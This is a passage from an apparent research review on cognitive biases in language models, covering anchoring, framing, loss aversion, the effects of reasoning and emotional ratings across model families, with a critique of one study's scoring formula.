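index = |(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)|

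An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the model's index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the other 40 questions, which followed an irrelevant slot-machine number, they required a significant difference averaging more than 20% of the original estimate.

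Every model anchored on some questions. The share ranged from 22.0% for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, to 60.5% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Alibaba made both, so one developer's models span the panel's full range. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each from a different developer, varied less, from 34.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 51.1% for Mistral-7B.

Slot-machine numbers affected the stronger models much less than did anchors that were part of the question. GPT-4o anchored on 12.8% of the slot-machine questions and 36.7% of the two-step ones, and Qwen3-235B on 5.0% and 33.3%. The smallest models didn't show this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, anchored on 67.5% of the slot-machine questions, more than on the two-step ones.

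Both measures ignore direction, which weakens the counts. Huang and colleagues report that some models moved the opposite way on a few questions, and they dropped the minus signs before averaging. A large enough reversal would therefore count as anchoring. The percentages are good evidence that numbers in a prompt disturb estimates in many families, but weaker evidence that the estimates always move toward those numbers.

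Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring in two of the models. Telling the model to first set out a standard for its answer lowered the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding helpful background knowledge raised Llama's share to 50.5% and left Qwen's unchanged.

Older and smaller models anchor too. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, studied six open models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma-2B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The questions were variants of the one about African countries in the United Nations, such as what percentage of members are South American or what percentage are French-speaking. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the averages because it might have been in the models' training text. The models assigned probabilities to answers from 0% to 100%, and the higher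 anchor mostly shifted these probabilities towards higher percentages, by amounts that varied substantially between models.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor itself contributed to each answer's probability by splitting the prompt into four parts, running the model on every combination of them, and averaging the difference that adding the anchor made. Some models whose estimates moved a lot did not show a matching change in the anchor's contribution. The size of a shift therefore does not reliably show how strongly a model responds to the anchor itself rather than to the rest of the prompt.

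### Prices and grades

People are more likely to ask a model to set a price or grade work than to answer a trivia question. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), five models set the launch price of a new smartwatch after seeing a low or a high number, with 20 runs for each. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13.12% and GPT-4.5 had one of 5.67%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and Perplexity's Sonar each gave the same price in every run, whichever number they saw.

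The study concludes that anchoring depends on the model and is not universal, but one question is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A model that gives the same price 40 times has very high confidence in that answer, and Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that such a model would be hard to shift with an anchor on that question but might be easy to shift on another. Still, the Gemini result is consistent with Gemini 2.0 Flash's high resistance to anchoring in Knipper and colleagues' panel and with the behaviour of both Gemini models in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*.

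Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' outputs, and a judge may see the grade a text received in an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that earlier grade affects the new one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. The control prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The treatment prompt added a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

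Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades after seeing the note. The average change was −0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, −0.41 for GPT-4.1, −0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.07 for Gemma-2-9B. Among the three Llama models, it was −0.25 for the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.03 for the 70-billion one and −0.01 for the 8-billion one, which was the only judge without a clear shift.

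After the models saw the note, these changes lowered Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14 points. But the smallest Llama model shifted more than Claude relative to how much each model's grades normally vary, so the ranking of the judges by size of shift depends on the unit.

This experiment may not measure anchoring in the usual sense. Every prior score was a failing grade, so the judges might have marked the text down because they learned that it had failed before. The output probabilities support this reading. Adding the note moved them a lot, while changing the prior score from one failing value to another moved them comparatively little, a pattern that was clearest in GPT-4.1. If the judges were anchoring on the number itself, a prior score of 1 should lower their grades much more than a prior score of 3.5. Testing high prior scores would help separate the two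 explanations.

### When following the number is reasonable

AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Someone who doesn't know how many fjords Norway has can sensibly use a figure from an encyclopaedia, but not one from a slot machine, so an experiment with only one kind of number can't be used to distinguish good judgement from bias.

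In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, An-Sheng Jhang took this further by presenting identical numbers in two ways. The experiment used 30 questions from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang described the same number as coming from an unrelated random-number generator in one version of the prompt and from a reliable reference source in the other.

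The index resembles Huang and colleagues' but uses logarithms, so that questions about small and large quantities count equally:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)]/[ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 120, which makes the anchors 180 and 80. A model that answers 132 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one has an index of ln(1.2)/ln(2.25), or about 0.22. Jhang calculated this index for each source and subtracted the random-number result from the reliable-source result. If a model hasn't learned the answer, the difference should be large, because its estimate should depend on the reference source and not on the random number. A model that has learned the answer can give it without relying on either source, so a small difference is not necessarily a fault.

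The experiment covered six setups, with models ranging from Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B to recent systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their responses to numbers labelled as random differed greatly. Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates moved almost as far apart as the anchors did. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.04 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In a preregistered test, random numbers had no statistically significant effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b.

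Politeness towards a knowledgeable questioner is unlikely to explain Qwen3-8B's result, since the prompt said the number was random. But the difference between Qwen3-8B and the other models may not be due to model family, because it was by far the smallest model whose size is public and Jhang ran it with its reasoning mode off. Preliminary checks also showed that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions for a fair test, so their small shifts might disappear or grow on harder questions.

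The answer format also affected the results here. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B became less biased, with its index for random numbers falling from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b became more biased, with its index rising from 0.04 to 0.20. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.91 to 0.14.

### Where the anchor acts inside the model

Similar behaviour could come from different processing inside each family. Owusu and colleagues used their multiple-choice version of the slot-machine test to look for the parts of Llama and Qwen that carry the anchor's influence. For each prompt, they took the model's score for the correct option, before conversion to a probability, and subtracted its score for the option matching the anchor. A smaller difference means that the model favours the correct option less strongly over the anchor option. Anchors reduced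 this difference on average in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers can treat a transformer as a network of components, such as attention heads, joined by connections that pass information forward. Owusu and colleagues estimated how much each connection contributed to the anchor's effect and kept a small set of the highest-ranked ones, called a circuit. They then ran the control prompt but replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the anchor's influence, keeping it in its unanchored state should be enough to restore the unanchored result.

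The faithfulness score is the share of the gap between the anchored and control results that the circuit recovers. Suppose the difference between the two options is 2.0 in the control prompt and 0.5 in the anchored one. A circuit that raises it to 1.7 has recovered 1.2 of the missing 1.5, so its faithfulness is 0.8. The best method of ranking connections averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 across circuits of different sizes. Methods that ranked whole components never scored above 0.71, which suggests that anchoring doesn't come from a few biased components.

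In Llama, the most important connections started in the earlier layers, and their importance dropped sharply after the middle of the network. In Qwen, they were more common in the middle and later layers. This difference remained after instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues had already traced anchoring to early layers and concluded that it is a shallow effect, but they looked at only ten questions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their finding fits the new results for Llama but not those for Qwen.

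Within each model, much the same circuit processed low and high anchors. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections, about two-thirds were the same for both, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. This is some evidence that each model has a general way of responding to a number in the prompt.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model also shared about 65% of their top connections. Circuits often transferred well between them for high anchors, but transfer was weak for low anchors. The base Qwen model's own low-anchor circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, while a circuit of the same size from the tuned version scored 0.29. The tuned models had also responded least consistently to low anchors in Owusu and Feldman's earlier experiment. Instruction tuning seems to leave the anchor's influence in roughly the same layers but change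 which connections matter most, so a fix designed for a base model might not work on its tuned version.

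## Do framing and loss aversion run in the human direction in every family?

When models answer without reasoning first, framing usually shifts their choices in the human direction, across models from several developers. Loss aversion is less consistent. Kraishan provides the main evidence against a shared human direction, reporting that both biases ran the opposite way in all seven models tested. But that result may come from a scoring error, because Kraishan's formula subtracts the two answers in the opposite order from the benchmark that supplied the questions.

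### Seven models that agree with one another

Kraishan tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a thinking mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The questions were 30 workplace decisions from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. Kraishan repeated every prompt ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The table shows the average scores, where a positive number should mean a shift in the human direction. The last column gives the averages for the 20 older models that Malberg and colleagues tested, which they scored with their own formula.

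| Bias | Kraishan: average | 95% interval | Malberg and colleagues: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | +0.39 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | +0.11 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | +0.07 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | +0.15 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | +0.41 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | +0.33 |

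In all seven models, the scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation of commitment (the tendency to stick with a failing decision because one made it oneself) were negative, and the score for anchoring was positive. Only availability varied in sign, with a score of +0.03 in Qwen3's thinking version and slightly negative scores in the other six.

Taken at face value, the models agree with one another but not with people. DeepSeek's and Claude's framing scores have the same sign, opposite to that of the human result. Imitation of human judgements in the pretraining text would be an odd explanation for a shift away from them.

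Kraishan tested each bias with only five questions, and because all seven models answered the same five, their results are not 35 independent tests. Kraishan therefore averaged each question's scores across models and settings, and tested whether the five averages differed from zero. After a correction for testing six biases, only anchoring (p = .037) and framing (p = .010) differed significantly from zero. Loss aversion has the largest average, but its interval includes zero because its scores varied widely across the five questions.

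### Framing in models from more developers

The framing questions in this benchmark test attribute framing, which involves no gambles. A manager reads a percentage worded either positively (80% of customers were satisfied, say) or negatively (20% were dissatisfied), then rates something on a seven-point scale. People give lower ratings after the negative wording. This bias is one of the more uniform ones in Malberg and colleagues' panel. All 20 models scored above zero, and 19 of them scored between 0.29 and 0.55. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which often failed to choose an answer.

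In risky-choice framing, such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the wording of a choice changes people's willingness to gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested for this effect in models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, all answering without reasoning. Each of their four scenarios put 600 units at risk, such as people in an outbreak or hectares in a wildfire. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved either all or none. Each scenario had a gain version ("200 people are saved") and a loss version ("400 people will die").

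The framing gap is the percentage of safe choices after gain wording minus the percentage after loss wording. A positive gap is in the human direction. In the last column, the models could first read four short information cards about the options.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
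| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models moved in the human direction, but by very different amounts. Tversky and Kahneman originally found a 50-point gap in people, which is within the models' range. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students, who showed a 19-point gap in decisions made after reading at most one card. That gap is hard to compare with the models' gaps because the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and each topic came in only one wording.

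The ranking of the models is fragile, because paraphrasing the scenarios while keeping every number the same changed the gap without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The cards narrowed the gap in five models and widened it slightly in GPT-4o-mini. But most of the cards contained reasons to avoid the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

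For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario worded as deaths. That scenario closely resembles the famous disease problem, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training text. They may also have been responding to the explicit mention of death. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation is right.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) examines how copies of a model choose without communicating. Claude, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Kimi and Doubao all showed strong reversals of choice when the prompt changed. DeepSeek was comparatively stable, so even a widespread framing effect need not be equally strong in every family.

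Framing also affects advice, though often less dramatically. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) covers high-stakes questions that present the same probability as a gain or as a loss. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets across seven models. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals.

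Whether people show the framing effect depends on the test. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which the framing effect in the disease problem largely disappeared once he accounted for how people interpret the numbers. "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 are saved, which makes the safe option better than the experimenter intended. A model could learn this reading from ordinary text, in which case its change of choice would partly reflect a reasonable interpretation of the wording.

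### Does reasoning reduce these biases?

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgement, which suggests that models that reason for longer should be less biased. Kraishan tested this by comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same family, using the size of each score and ignoring its sign. The reasoning models' scores were 0.031 larger on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .157).

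For Claude and GPT-5.1, Kraishan compared the same model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version always reason, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3's instruct version. Any difference within those two pairs could also come from differences in training.

Kraishan also tried to vary the amount of reasoning by requesting a maximum number of tokens. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models produced under each limit.

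| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limit but rarely used much of it. OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converted the token limit into an effort level, and all three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. Nothing enforced the limit for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's went over 1,024 tokens. An experimenter who recorded only the requested limits would have missed that Claude's reasoning increased a lot while GPT-5.1's increased almost not at all.

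Kraishan therefore measured reasoning by the number of tokens each model actually produced. The bias did not reliably shrink as reasoning increased in any of the four models. Claude provides the best test because its reasoning ranged from nothing to about 800 tokens. An instruction to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by an average of 0.015, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = .057).

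Reasoning models look very different when the task is a choice between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, varying the wording, the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation. They compared the models' and people's choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

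The leading models split by training into a reasoning group and a conversational group, each including models from several developers. The choices of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or more with the payoff-maximising chooser's. For the conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Models in the same group correlated with each other at more than 0.8, and models in different groups typically at 0.6 or lower. On these gambles, DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled OpenAI's reasoning model more than it resembled DeepSeek's own chat model.

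Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models behaved much like people. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The conversational models were less consistent than people between the gain and loss versions of a gamble, while the reasoning models were highly consistent.

Ge and colleagues count switching between gambles as consistent when gains become losses. The loss versions turn each payoff into a matching loss, so someone who prefers gamble A for gains should prefer gamble B for losses. But a person who follows the classic human pattern of playing safe with gains and taking risks with losses also switches. Reasoning models' close match to the payoff-maximising chooser is therefore stronger evidence than their consistency that they lack this pattern.

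The type of question may explain why reasoning made such a difference for Ge and colleagues and none for Kraishan. A model can use reasoning to calculate the average payoff of a gamble, but most of Kraishan's questions ask for a rating or an allocation, with no formula for the right answer. Bini and colleagues' older models had become more human-like on preference questions even where the payoffs were easy to calculate, so general ability alone doesn't produce the change. In the open models that Ge and colleagues compared, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be the main difference between the two groups.

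### Could expected value explain the reversals?

Kraishan suggests that the reversed loss-aversion scores might come from models that maximise expected value, meaning the average payoff. The loss-aversion questions offer a sure gain or a coin flip between a larger gain and a loss as big as the sure gain. Suppose the sure gain is $100, and the coin flip either wins $400 or loses $100. The average payoff of the flip is

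½ × 400 − ½ × 100 = $150

A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average, takes the flip. Now suppose a loss-averse chooser gives each lost dollar 2.25 times the weight of a gained one, a standard estimate for people. To this person, the flip is worth

½ × 400 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = $87.50

The loss-averse chooser therefore takes the sure $100. The next table repeats the calculation for three prizes.

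| Prize if the flip wins | Value to the risk-neutral chooser | Value to the loss-averse chooser | Who takes the flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $75.00 | $12.50 | Neither |
| $400 | $150.00 | $87.50 | Only the risk-neutral chooser |
| $500 | $200.00 | $137.50 | Both |

These two people make different choices only if the prize is between $300 and $425. Malberg and colleagues describe the flip as more profitable on average, which is true only when the prize is more than three times the sure gain. But they require the prize to be just more than twice the sure gain. With a $250 prize, their test would classify a risk-neutral model as loss-averse. Differences in prize size might also explain why Kraishan's five questions gave such varied results.

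In Malberg and colleagues' panel, loss-aversion scores ranged from about 0 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.69 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.73 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. Some of this difference between families may reflect how often a model calculated the average payoff, or a general dislike of risk, rather than the weight it gave to losses.

Other evidence suggests that loss aversion is weak in language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally. Models in this range would accept many coin-flip bets that a typical person refuses.

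But expected value can't explain the framing result. The framing questions don't contain a gamble, and a chooser who cares only about average payoffs should ignore the wording, which would give a framing score of 0, not −0.336. The explanation also fits the pattern across models poorly. If the negative loss-aversion scores came from calculating payoffs, one would expect reasoning models to have the most negative ones, but the most negative score in Kraishan's panel, −0.87, came from the non-reasoning version of Qwen3.

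### Could post-training have overcorrected?

Kraishan's other suggestion is that preference training taught models to avoid familiar human errors so strongly that they now err in the opposite direction. There is some precedent for models learning to avoid such errors. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors on reasoning puzzles became more common as language models got larger, then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. Overcorrection could in principle also reverse the framing effect. For example, a model that had learned to treat flattering statistics as unreliable might rate a proposal lower because it cites an 80% satisfaction rate.

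Evidence from other models makes overcorrection unlikely as a general explanation. The models in Malberg and colleagues' panel had also been post-trained, and all of them scored in the human direction on the same kind of framing question. Several of Chandramouli and Gernand's models date from 2025, as some of Kraishan's do, and their framing gaps were large and in the human direction. To fit these results, overcorrection would have to affect ratings but not risky choices, and to have begun only recently.

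Ge and colleagues studied post-training more directly by comparing saved versions of the open Olmo 3 models from successive training stages, and found no systematic effect of preference training on choices between gambles. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, by contrast, raises the possibility that preference training and instruction tuning make models cautious under uncertainty, but its evidence is observational. The most direct test would be to score models on Kraishan's questions before and after preference training, which nobody has yet done.

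### A possible sign error

The reversals may instead come from the arithmetic. In its usual form, Malberg and colleagues' formula is

score = k(control − treatment)/(larger of the two answers)

Kraishan's formula instead subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer and divides by the length of the scale. In both formulas, the factor k (+1 or −1) is meant to make shifts in the human direction positive. Because the order of subtraction differs, k must have opposite signs in the two formulas for the same question. Kraishan describes k as the benchmark's own parameter, applied as the benchmark specifies.

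Suppose a model follows the human pattern, rating a proposal 5.5 out of 7 after the positive wording and 3.5 after the negative wording. The benchmark uses the positive wording as the control, and k must be +1 if higher options are more favourable. With that k, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives (5.5 − 3.5)/5.5, or +0.36, while Kraishan's gives (3.5 − 5.5)/6, or −0.33. The two studies' actual framing averages are +0.41 and −0.336, respectively.

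If the framing score of −0.336 were correct, models would have rated things about two points higher on a seven-point scale after the negative wording. It would be strange for seven models to do that when none of the 20 earlier ones did.

The same mistake would explain why only anchoring came out positive. Malberg and colleagues also have a more general formula, which measures each answer's distance from a reference point. If the reference point is an anchor at option 10 and the model's answer rises from 5 to 6.6, the distance shrinks from 5 to 3.4. The score is then positive with k = +1, and so is treatment minus control. A high anchor would therefore get a positive score in both studies, while every bias scored with the usual formula would change sign. In the table of averages, the other five biases all have opposite signs in the two studies, and escalation and confirmation are almost the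 same size in both.

Kraishan attributes the disagreement with Malberg and colleagues to repeated sampling, the small number of questions or the newer models. None of these would obviously reverse five biases at once. Still, the published formulas don't prove an error. Kraishan says that positive scores always represent the human direction, and the analysis code could have switched k before applying it. The code and scored data are public, so the simplest check is whether the models' raw ratings went down after the negative wording.

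If the signs are wrong, correcting them would put framing and loss aversion in the human direction in all seven models. The models would agree with one another as much as before. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models would also stand, since it uses only the size of the scores. But Kraishan found that the scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative as the models reasoned for longer, and with the signs corrected, that would be a shift towards the human biases.

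## Do models share human biases of feeling?

Models from different developers share some patterns of reported feeling, but people don't show all of them. In the widest test, every model's ratings of wins rose far more slowly than the sums of money, a stronger form of a human tendency. Most of the models also rated a win as stronger than an equal loss, which people don't do in the same task. Emotional wording usually shifts models' judgements in a predictable direction, but by widely varying amounts. In one large comparison, smaller models shifted more.

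### Feeling as a shortcut in people

People often use their feelings about something as a quick guide to the facts about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a sense of goodness or badness, conscious or not. People who like a technology tend to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who dislike it do the opposite. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (2021) gives the examples of nuclear power and motorcycles, which people rate as dangerous and not very useful, and vaccines and antibiotics, which they rate as safe and useful. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

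People might produce the same pattern without relying on feeling, by weighing risks against benefits and reporting the balance whether they are asked about risk or benefit. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this by asking 54 students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and giving about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. Rushing should weaken the pattern if it comes from careful weighing and strengthen it if it comes from feeling. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the rushed students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the time limit and +0.07 without it.

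In a second experiment, information that made an item look better or worse overall changed people's judgements of both its risks and its benefits. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020) found almost the same correlation when people rated risks and benefits together (−0.85) as when they rated them separately (−0.86). Those figures come from group averages, so we can infer little from them about how any one person reached a rating.

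Researchers can measure the feelings a language model reports, such as a number for how happy a win would make it, and the effect of a prompted emotion, such as an instruction to answer as if afraid. Neither measurement shows whether the model experiences anything.

### Wins that outweigh losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg asked nine post-trained models from six developers, plus one base model, how wins and losses would feel. Each prompt told the model that it was about to pick one of two shapes at random, and that the correct shape would win (or lose) it a stated sum between £0.20 and £12. The model rated how it would feel about that result, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Every rating came from a separate call, so the model couldn't compare one amount with another. Marks and Vollberg ran each post-trained model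 as 30 simulated participants, with 80 ratings each.

They fitted a curve to each model's ratings of wins:

rating = β × (amount in pounds)^ρ

The scale β is the rating of a £1 win, and the exponent ρ determines how quickly the rating grows with the amount. Losses have their own β and ρ, with a minus sign in front. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. A standard estimate of ρ for people is 0.88, which means doubling the money multiplies its value by 1.84. If ρ is 0.20, doubling the money multiplies the rating by only 1.15.

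The table gives the fitted values for the nine post-trained models. The last column comes from a separate task in which the models chose between gambles and sure sums. A loss-aversion value of 1 means wins and losses count equally.

| Model | £1 win | £1 loss | Exponent, wins | Exponent, losses | Loss aversion in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +25.0 | −17.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
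| Gemini 3 Flash | +37.7 | −13.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | +27.8 | −21.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +18.4 | −15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +22.0 | −23.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +24.7 | −8.0 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | +47.9 | −29.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 nano | +26.7 | −23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | +14.0 | −12.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.08 |

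All 18 exponents are between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with a human figure of 0.88. Every model therefore has the human pattern, in which each extra pound matters less than the one before, but in a much more extreme form. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted curve, a 20p win rates about 24 and a £12 win about 27, so sixty times the money adds only about three points. The comparison with people is loose because the human figure comes from choices, not ratings of feeling.

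The rating scale may exaggerate the pattern because it stops at 50, which leaves GPT-4o mini almost no room to rate a £12 win above a £1 win. Marks and Vollberg suggest repeating the test with a wider or unlimited scale but have not done so.

The rating scale had equal room on both sides, so it is less likely to explain the difference between wins and losses. Gemini 3 Flash's raw ratings averaged about +38 for wins of up to £2 and about −9.5 for losses of the same size, making them about four times as strong for wins. For amounts from £6 to £12, the averages were about +50 and −26. Eight of the nine models rated wins as stronger than losses at every amount tested. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses as stronger below about £2 and wins as stronger above it. People in an earlier study with the same kind of task rated wins and losses as about equally strong.

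The size of this asymmetry can vary widely among models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's models, the gap between a £1 win and a £1 loss is about 1 point for GPT-5.2 and 18 points for GPT-4o mini. Of Meta's two models, Llama 3.1 70B slightly favours losses at £1, while Llama 4 Maverick strongly favours wins.

### The same amounts, rated side by side

Marks and Vollberg then varied how much GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 could compare the wins and losses they were rating. In one version, each prompt included the model's own earlier answers. In another, the model rated all 40 wins and losses together in a single prompt. The exponents were 0.16 to 0.20 for isolated ratings, 0.34 to 0.56 when prompts included earlier answers, and 0.87 to 0.98 for the full list. An exponent of 1 would be a straight line.

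Kimi K2.5 rated a £10 win about 1.6 times as high as a £1 win when each appeared alone, and about nine times as high when they appeared in the same list. The tendency to rate wins as stronger than losses also disappeared in GPT-5 nano's list ratings and reversed slightly in Kimi's. A model given only one amount has no information about whether £12 is large or small for this experiment, so the missing context may partly explain why ratings of single amounts rose so little with the amount.

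The list ratings are not necessarily a better measure of feeling. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano answered the question about happiness by copying each amount, rounded to a whole number, so winning £12 scored +12 and losing £12 scored −12. The list also changed the answer format, but the version with earlier answers kept the original format and still produced straighter curves. Both models showed the same straightening when the wins and losses were percentage changes in a share price.

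In the choice task, the models mostly followed average payoffs. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Loss aversion was weak across the nine models. Eight had loss-aversion values between 0.88 and 1.19, compared with human estimates of 1.96 and 2.25. Llama 4 Maverick's value was higher, at 1.59, but none of the standard formulas fitted its choices well.

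The models rated wins more strongly than losses, but this had little effect on their choices, so the ratings are weak support for the reversed loss aversion that Kraishan reported in workplace decisions. Marks and Vollberg could not consistently predict choices better from a model's own ratings than from the amounts of money. One possible reason is that every choice puts two outcomes side by side, and most of the asymmetry also disappeared when the models rated outcomes side by side. Comparison seems to affect people differently, since their loss aversion is clearer in choices than in separate ratings of feeling.

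Low loss aversion was not the norm in OpenAI's older models. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people. The models played a 90-round gambling game and answered a happiness question every two or three rounds. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were similar to people, and GPT-4.1 was less loss averse. Studies that test different versions of GPT could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

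The happiness ratings in that game were more stable across versions. Like the people, all four models reported more happiness after wins than after losses. Their ratings also responded to the difference between the result and the average payoff about as strongly as people's did. But the models' baseline happiness was higher than people's in every version, and past results affected the ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer than they affected people's. Wang and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so the higher baseline could be specific to that developer.

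### A hint from one base model

Preference training may explain why models' ratings favour wins, because people tend to prefer agreeable, positive answers. To check, Marks and Vollberg examined the base model of Llama-3.1-405B, which has had no preference training. Its average fitted ratings were +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, and its curves were as flat as those of the post-trained models, with an exponent of about 0.07. If this result holds up, post-training can't be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the pretraining text may be responsible, since people use positive words more often than negative ones.

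They call the result preliminary for good reasons. It comes from one model, which the provider withdrew before the main experiment, so nobody can rerun the test through that provider with the final prompts. The earlier prompts didn't state that the chance of winning was 50%. They also ended mid-sentence for the base model to complete, while the post-trained models answered a question. In 191 of about 4,600 usable ratings, the base model just repeated the amount of money, but removing these and the few other suspect answers left the gap almost unchanged, at +43 and −33.

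### Emotions in moral judgements

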